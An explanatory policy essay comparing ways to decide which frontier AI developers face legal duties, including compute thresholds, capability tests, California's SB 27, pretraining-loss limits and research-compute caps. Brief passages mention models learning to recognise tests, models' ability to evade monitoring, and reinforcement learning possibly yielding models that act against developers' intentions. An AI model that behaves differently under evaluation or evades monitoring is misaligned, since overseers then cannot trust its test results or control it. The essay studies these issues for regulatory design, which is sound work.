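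A leading company could benefit from such rules without special treatment. It already employs safety researchers and publishes reports on its models, so a legal duty to do these things adds little to its costs. A new competitor would first have to hire the people and develop the procedures. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly on the grounds that, without the law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A company could make this argument because it sincerely wanted safer competition or because it wanted its rivals to bear the same costs.

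Training is already so expensive, however, that compliance makes entering the market only a little harder. Cottier and colleagues expected that only the best-funded organisations could finance frontier models once the largest runs cost more than $1 billion. Even at 10^26 FLOP, a $3 million compliance team is unlikely to deter a developer that can raise at least $120 million for a run and several times that for experiments.

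Rules could still protect the leaders by slowing the few companies that might catch up with them. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold", which included a $500 million revenue test. WIRED countered that a handful of promising startups arguably could, since building a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars. Sacks's argument fits these companies best. Reporting duties would probably slow them very little. A licensing system could slow them much more, especially if regulators dealt faster with companies they already knew.

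The leaked draft is poor evidence that Anthropic wanted to burden its competitors. Self-certified evaluators and a high threshold for blocking models would make compliance easier for every covered company, including a new one. Hashim thinks the draft came from a company that the government had targeted and that wanted to protect itself. That would also be self-interest, but it would harm the public rather than competitors, by weakening protection from dangerous models.

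### The cost of testing everyone

Abolishing the compute threshold wouldn't necessarily help small developers. The 2024 Transformer essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that if regulators measured dangerous abilities directly, with no filter to decide which models to test, they would have to require expensive tests of every new model. It called this a "death knell for many startups" and a waste of time for thousands of models that nobody expects to be dangerous.

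Suppose a thorough set of tests costs $200,000 per model, which is another invented figure. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that is less than 0.2 percent of the training cost. A run of 10^23 FLOP costs $120,000 to $560,000, so the tests could cost more than the training. Testing the 33 models that Epoch AI had found above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 would cost $6.6 million in total, while testing the 324 or more that it thought were above 10^23 would cost at least $64.8 million.

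A regulator could lower these costs by giving small models a quick automated test and examining only those with worrying results. Some tests, such as AISI's simulated network attack, are already cheap to run, but designing them and interpreting the results takes skilled staff. Transformer's warning applies most strongly to rules that require the same full examination of every model.

The essay also assumed that the threshold would rise slowly, so that only a handful of the largest companies would ever have to comply. California's AB 1 would instead lower it tenfold. With each such reduction, the compute threshold protects small developers less, and they depend more on revenue floors and lighter tiers.

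## Would another way of choosing whom to regulate work better?

Training compute is only one way to decide which developers have legal duties. A law could instead base those duties on what a model can do, how much its developer spends, how far the model is behind the best ones, or how people use it. Researchers, company executives and legislators have proposed such alternatives, many in late 2026.

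### Testing for dangerous abilities

A government worried about hacking could test models for hacking ability and regulate those that score above a set level. Such a test measures the danger far more directly than a FLOP count does. A developer couldn't escape the rules by finding a way to train the same model with less compute, and a large model that scored below the level would be exempt.

Someone would still have to decide which models to test. Public benchmark scores offer an easy first screen. Epoch AI rates a model on its capabilities index once the model has results from at least four benchmarks, and it runs some tests itself to reduce the effect of developers publishing only their best results. But a general index is a poor guide to particular dangers. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind the frontier overall, yet it managed none of the browser attacks that the best American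 models could carry out. The index also leaves out protein-design models, which aren't tested on these benchmarks.

Tests also become less useful over time. Epoch AI finds that the leading models tend to score near the maximum on a benchmark within one to three years, so the benchmark no longer separates them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had this problem with its own software tasks. It rates each task by how long a human expert needs to complete it, and a model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

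If a law applied to models with a time horizon above 24 hours, Opus 4.6 would be exempt on the central estimate. But its true time horizon could be almost three times the limit, or about the same as the roughly five hours METR had estimated for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the estimate is so uncertain because the test had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a human.

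In November 2026 METR published results from a new set of tasks, many of them longer and more open-ended. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the old chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. At that pace, a test whose longest tasks are eight times as long as today's models can handle is useful for about a year.

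One of the new tasks asked models to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who didn't find any of the results useful. Another asked models to score philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people. Tasks like these probably reveal more about a model's ability to do research than a coding problem with a known answer does. But they need experts to mark the answers, and those experts may disagree. A developer facing expensive duties would also have a strong reason to challenge the marks.

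High benchmark scores also don't always mean that a model can do the same work outside the test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real research is messier than a test, so the figures needn't match, but a gap that large makes it hard to choose a score at which duties should begin.

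Evaluators also need access to the most advanced models, which companies often use internally for months before release. METR got unusually deep access to Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A regulator with legal powers could see such evidence without having to publish it, but it would still have to know that a model existed.

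Capability tests are therefore much better at deciding how strictly to treat a model than at finding it.

### Choosing the developer instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should focus on the companies that develop frontier AI, not on their individual models. Under a developer-based trigger, a company takes on duties because of its size or spending, and those duties can cover everything it builds.

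Regulating companies rather than individual models would fix a strange result of California's SB 53, which imposes almost no duties on a large company for its best model if the company trained it with less than 10^26 FLOP. It also suits the duties themselves, because security, internal use of unreleased models and safety decisions are the responsibility of the whole organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), to which Ball and Ramakrishnan both contributed, recommends that auditors examine the whole company for this reason. It points out that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it.

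Spending is also fairly easy to check, because companies already keep accounts. Deciding which spending counts is harder. Google employs many researchers who have nothing to do with frontier models, and some of its engineers improve both search and Gemini. Companies could relabel their work to avoid a narrow definition, but a broad one would cover large companies that do no frontier research.

A spending test also exempts small developers, however dangerous their models. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year, so it could have spent six times as much on salaries and still fallen just short of $1 billion. The definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* depends on performance, so it would cover a company like MiniMax if that company's models were close enough to the best.

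California's SB 27 combines the two kinds of test by covering only developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The spending includes both staff pay and computing, according to Lifland and colleagues. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) says the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories.

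The bill would impose two main restrictions on those companies from April 2027. It would cap the share of their computing they can use for frontier AI research, and make them wait before using a new frontier model in that research. While waiting, a company could still train and test the model, use it for safety and security, and sell access to it. The aim is to slow the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The bill doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait.

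SB 27 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so Lifland and colleagues worry that a company could avoid the wait by doing its research with a new model trained with slightly less. How much this matters depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the wait is six months and the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a new model just under 10^25 FLOP can match a six-month-old model that took 2.4 × 10^25, or 7.7 × 10^25 if the compute needed falls 60-fold a year. The loophole would therefore be serious for a company whose best models take a few times 10^25 FLOP, as some of Anthropic's may, but smaller for one that relies on runs of 10^27.

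The spending test has a similar problem. As Lifland and colleagues read the bill, the $1 billion must be spent on models above 10^25 FLOP, so a company could stay outside the rules by moving research to smaller models. It could also let a startup do the research using the company's newest model without waiting, and the company might then get the results.

The bill is at an early stage. The legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Congress could stop the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that a bipartisan draft federal law would override state rules on AI model development for three years.

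### Time behind the frontier

Brundage and colleagues count general-purpose AI as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best. A legislature could use this definition to decide whom to regulate. The regulator would record the best score each month, and a new model's developer would have duties if the model matched or beat the best score from 12 months earlier.

This definition has no FLOP figure to revise, and it works just as well for models that took little compute. It would cover the leading open-weight models, which have recently been about four months behind the best closed ones. It would also exempt models that were expensive to train but perform poorly.

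But the regulator needs a score for every model, so this approach has all the problems of capability tests. When a developer plans a model, it also can't be sure whether the finished model will be within a year of the leaders, because that depends on what its rivals release in the meantime. And if the best models are secret, the regulator will have to decide whether the year starts when a company first trains a model or when it releases the model.

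The range of abilities within that year also depends on the pace of progress. If time horizons double every six months, the best model from a year ago can handle tasks a quarter as long as today's best can. If they double every four months, it can handle tasks only an eighth as long. Faster progress would therefore make the definition cover models much weaker than the leaders. A dangerous model would also fall outside the definition after about a year, even if hospitals and small companies still had no defence against it. A relative compute threshold has the same fault.

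### A limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring models by pretraining loss, the average error a model makes when it predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques draw on abilities that a model gains by learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, an enormous body of data. Researchers often convert the loss, L, into perplexity:

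perplexity = e^L

A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He also expects models to get better at recognising tests, which would make capability evaluations less reliable. He therefore proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as finding a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

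A regulator could turn this into a legal trigger by keeping a secret collection of text that no developer could use for training. During pretraining, the developer would periodically test the model on that text. If the loss approached the limit, the developer would have to stop or notify the regulator. Loss falls predictably enough that the developer could also forecast it from smaller runs.

Loss has a clear advantage over a FLOP count because it reflects better data and methods as well as more compute. Kaplan considers loss a better guide to ability than training compute and calls it "an excellent research tool", but he opposes a limit based on loss alone.

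OpenAI's figures show what such a measure could reveal. The company published the loss of 13 models on text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The speedup may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI admits the test set is small, and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the way OpenAI measured loss explains the curve's shape. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation.

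Kaplan replied with three objections, the strongest of which is that loss misses what a model learns in reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o1 and o3, which both scored higher on Anthropic's capabilities index. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to show the least a model can do, but not the most, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The longer record supports him, since Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A regulator who watched only loss would have seen little reason for concern while models learned to reason through hard problems.

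Kaplan also argues that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, says he thinks changes to the training method could achieve this at almost no cost. Davidmanheim partly disagrees and considers pretraining loss harder to game than most alternatives, but accepts that a developer could easily game it by sabotaging the score on a known dataset. Testing on a secret text would help prevent this. Commercial incentives wouldn't deter it, because customers choose models for their abilities rather than their loss, whereas a company that faked a weak benchmark score might lose business.

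He also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and that flawed ones seem to have contributed to some recent incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, shares the worry about reinforcement learning but thinks Kaplan takes Anthropic's alignment scores too literally. There is still little evidence that reinforcement learning is more dangerous, but a limit on pretraining would give companies a real incentive to use more of it.

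Comparing models from different companies is also hard, because each company splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,170. If the first splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,800, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.65, so only the second crosses a limit of 0.70. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove the difference. In reply to Davidmanheim's criticism, people at OpenAI said such an adjustment was not hard.

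Kaplan wants developers to track three things besides loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal would also have outside auditors work inside the companies to verify the figures. This system would be much harder to evade than a limit on loss alone, but far too expensive to apply to every developer, so the regulator would still need a simpler way to choose a few companies.

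### Caps on research computing

Limits on individual models don't stop a company from improving its methods in smaller experiments, and most research computing goes to work other than final training runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes limiting how much of a company's computing goes to making AI more capable. The company could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research.

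Each company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, what it was for and how many chip-hours it took. It would then classify the jobs and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing for capabilities research, 19 percent for serving customers and 4 percent for other research. The rest is idle or runs filters against misuse. Capping capabilities research at 15 percent of computing would cut that company's capabilities research by about three-quarters.

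They estimate very roughly that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. They don't think a year would be enough to make AI safe, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting.

The cap depends on an honest division between research that makes models more capable and research that doesn't. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, but they admit to many edge cases. In the fuller version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), they accept that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing, a company that reported using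 15 percent for capabilities research could be using 21 percent.

SB 27 would start with weaker checks than this. Lifland and colleagues point out that it lets each developer choose how to measure its own computing and doesn't require independent verification until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins.

A percentage cap also lets a company do more capabilities research as it buys more chips. At 15 percent, a company with a million chips can use 150,000 for capabilities research. If it buys another million, it can use 300,000. According to Mowshowitz, one prominent AI commentator likes other parts of SB 27 but has mixed feelings about the bill because of these caps. Focal News reports that officials would adjust the caps every quarter, so they could tighten them as companies grew.

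A percentage cap would need a separate size test, such as the one in SB 27, to determine which developers it covers. A university laboratory or a startup with no customers may use nearly all its chips for research, so without a size test the cap would fall hardest on the smallest developers.

### Rules on models in use

A law could also place duties on the companies that run models for customers, such as checking on the heaviest users, regardless of who trained the models. Caputo (2025) warned early in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that developers were turning from larger pretraining runs to models that reason for longer when people use them, while most laws were based on the assumption that a model's ability came from pretraining.

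In an example from *Beyond Training*, also by Ansari, an ability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts or reasons at length. No training threshold in use would cover the smaller model, but a provider would see the customer's unusually heavy use.

Major providers already use the technology behind 15 of Ansari's 20 mechanisms, but that doesn't mean it would work as regulation. A second rater checked seven of the ratings, agreed with five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

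The ratings also hold only if the company running the model cooperates. A dishonest provider could lie about which model it was running, and a user could spread suspicious requests over many accounts. Large training runs appear in cloud records as long jobs from a few customers, whereas a provider handles enormous numbers of short requests, many sent by software. Reading those requests also intrudes much more on privacy than counting chip-hours. Private copies of open models would still escape the rules.

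### Four invented cases

The triggers are easier to compare when applied to the same four models. Three of these models ought to be subject to some legal duties, and one ought to be exempt.

- **A large laboratory's efficient model.** The company spends $5 billion a year on frontier research. Its new model is the best in the world and took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train.
- **A follower's open-weight model.** The company spends $300 million a year on research. Its model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and is four months behind the best closed models.
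- **A startup's large but harmless run.** The company spent $700 million in the past year, much of it on a single run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The model is 18 months behind the leaders and has no dangerous abilities.
- **A small biological model.** A university group trained it with 10^21 FLOP. It could help someone design a more dangerous virus.

The table's entries for the time and loss triggers are based on the assumption that scores reflect ability fairly well. The loss trigger covers any model with a loss as low as that of the best models six months earlier.

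| Trigger | Efficient model | Open-weight model | Startup's model | Biological model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Right result* | *Covered* | *Covered* | *Exempt* | *Covered* |
| Compute above 10^26 FLOP | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Compute above 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Capability tests | Covered | Covered, if tested before release | Exempt after testing | Covered, if someone thinks to test it |
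| Research spending above $1 billion | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| SB 27's spending and compute test | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Within a year of the best model | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Pretraining loss | Covered, unless its strength comes from reinforcement learning | Probably covered | Probably exempt | Exempt |
| More than 15 percent of computing used for research | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered, with most other university models |
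| Rules on companies that run models | Covered | Covered only on hosted services | Covered, with light duties | Covered only on hosted services |

The threshold of 10^26 FLOP used in American state laws misclassifies all four cases, and 10^25 classifies only the large laboratory correctly. This is partly because each case tests a known weakness of counting FLOP. For a model like GPT-6 Astra, which a very rich company trained with almost 10^27 FLOP, nearly every row would give the same answer.

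The startup's result is also less of a failure than it looks. Nobody could be sure before the run that the model would be harmless, so it was reasonable to ask the startup to report it. But it would be a mistake to keep the heavier duties after tests had shown that the model posed little risk.

Capability tests could classify all four cases correctly, but only if the regulator tested every model. Among the cheaper options, the one-year rule does best, but it can't determine whether a model is regulated until the model has a score. A developer knows its spending and planned compute before training begins, so only those two measures can trigger a duty to secure the weights from the start.

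### Which combinations cover the gaps

For duties such as reporting and security, a law could apply to any developer that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP or spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. The spending test would keep the large laboratory covered even if its next model took only 8 × 10^24 FLOP. SB 27 requires both conditions, which makes sense for a restriction as severe as a cap on research, because wrongly imposing one would seriously harm a company. Wrongly requiring a report would do far less harm, so one condition should be enough.

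Capability tests could then determine what else each developer must do. The startup would report its run and, if the model tested satisfactorily, would have no further obligations for it. The EU's AI Act already comes close, because a developer can contest its model's classification. American state laws would need a similar procedure.

Neither the compute test nor the spending test covers the follower's open-weight model. The regulator could cover it by using the one-year rule to choose models for testing, ideally before their developers publish the weights. If the developer is abroad and refuses, the government can still test the model as soon as it is public, as Britain and the United States did when Moonshot made Kimi K3 available. Rules for hosting companies would reduce misuse of the copies those companies run. The government would have to rely on better defences against misuse of private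 copies.

Pretraining loss would be more useful for checking the threshold than for choosing whom to regulate. If large developers reported both loss and FLOP for each model, the regulator could see when models below 10^25 FLOP began to match the loss of models it had once thought worth examining. That would be direct evidence that the threshold was too high. Developers would also have to report scores after post-training, or the regulator would miss gains like o1's, which don't show up in pretraining loss.

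None of these combinations reliably identifies the biological model, because its developer is small, it needs little compute, and general-purpose benchmarks don't measure what makes it dangerous. A regulator could ask biologists which kinds of model to test, but would have to rely on data controls and DNA screening to guard against models nobody thinks to test.
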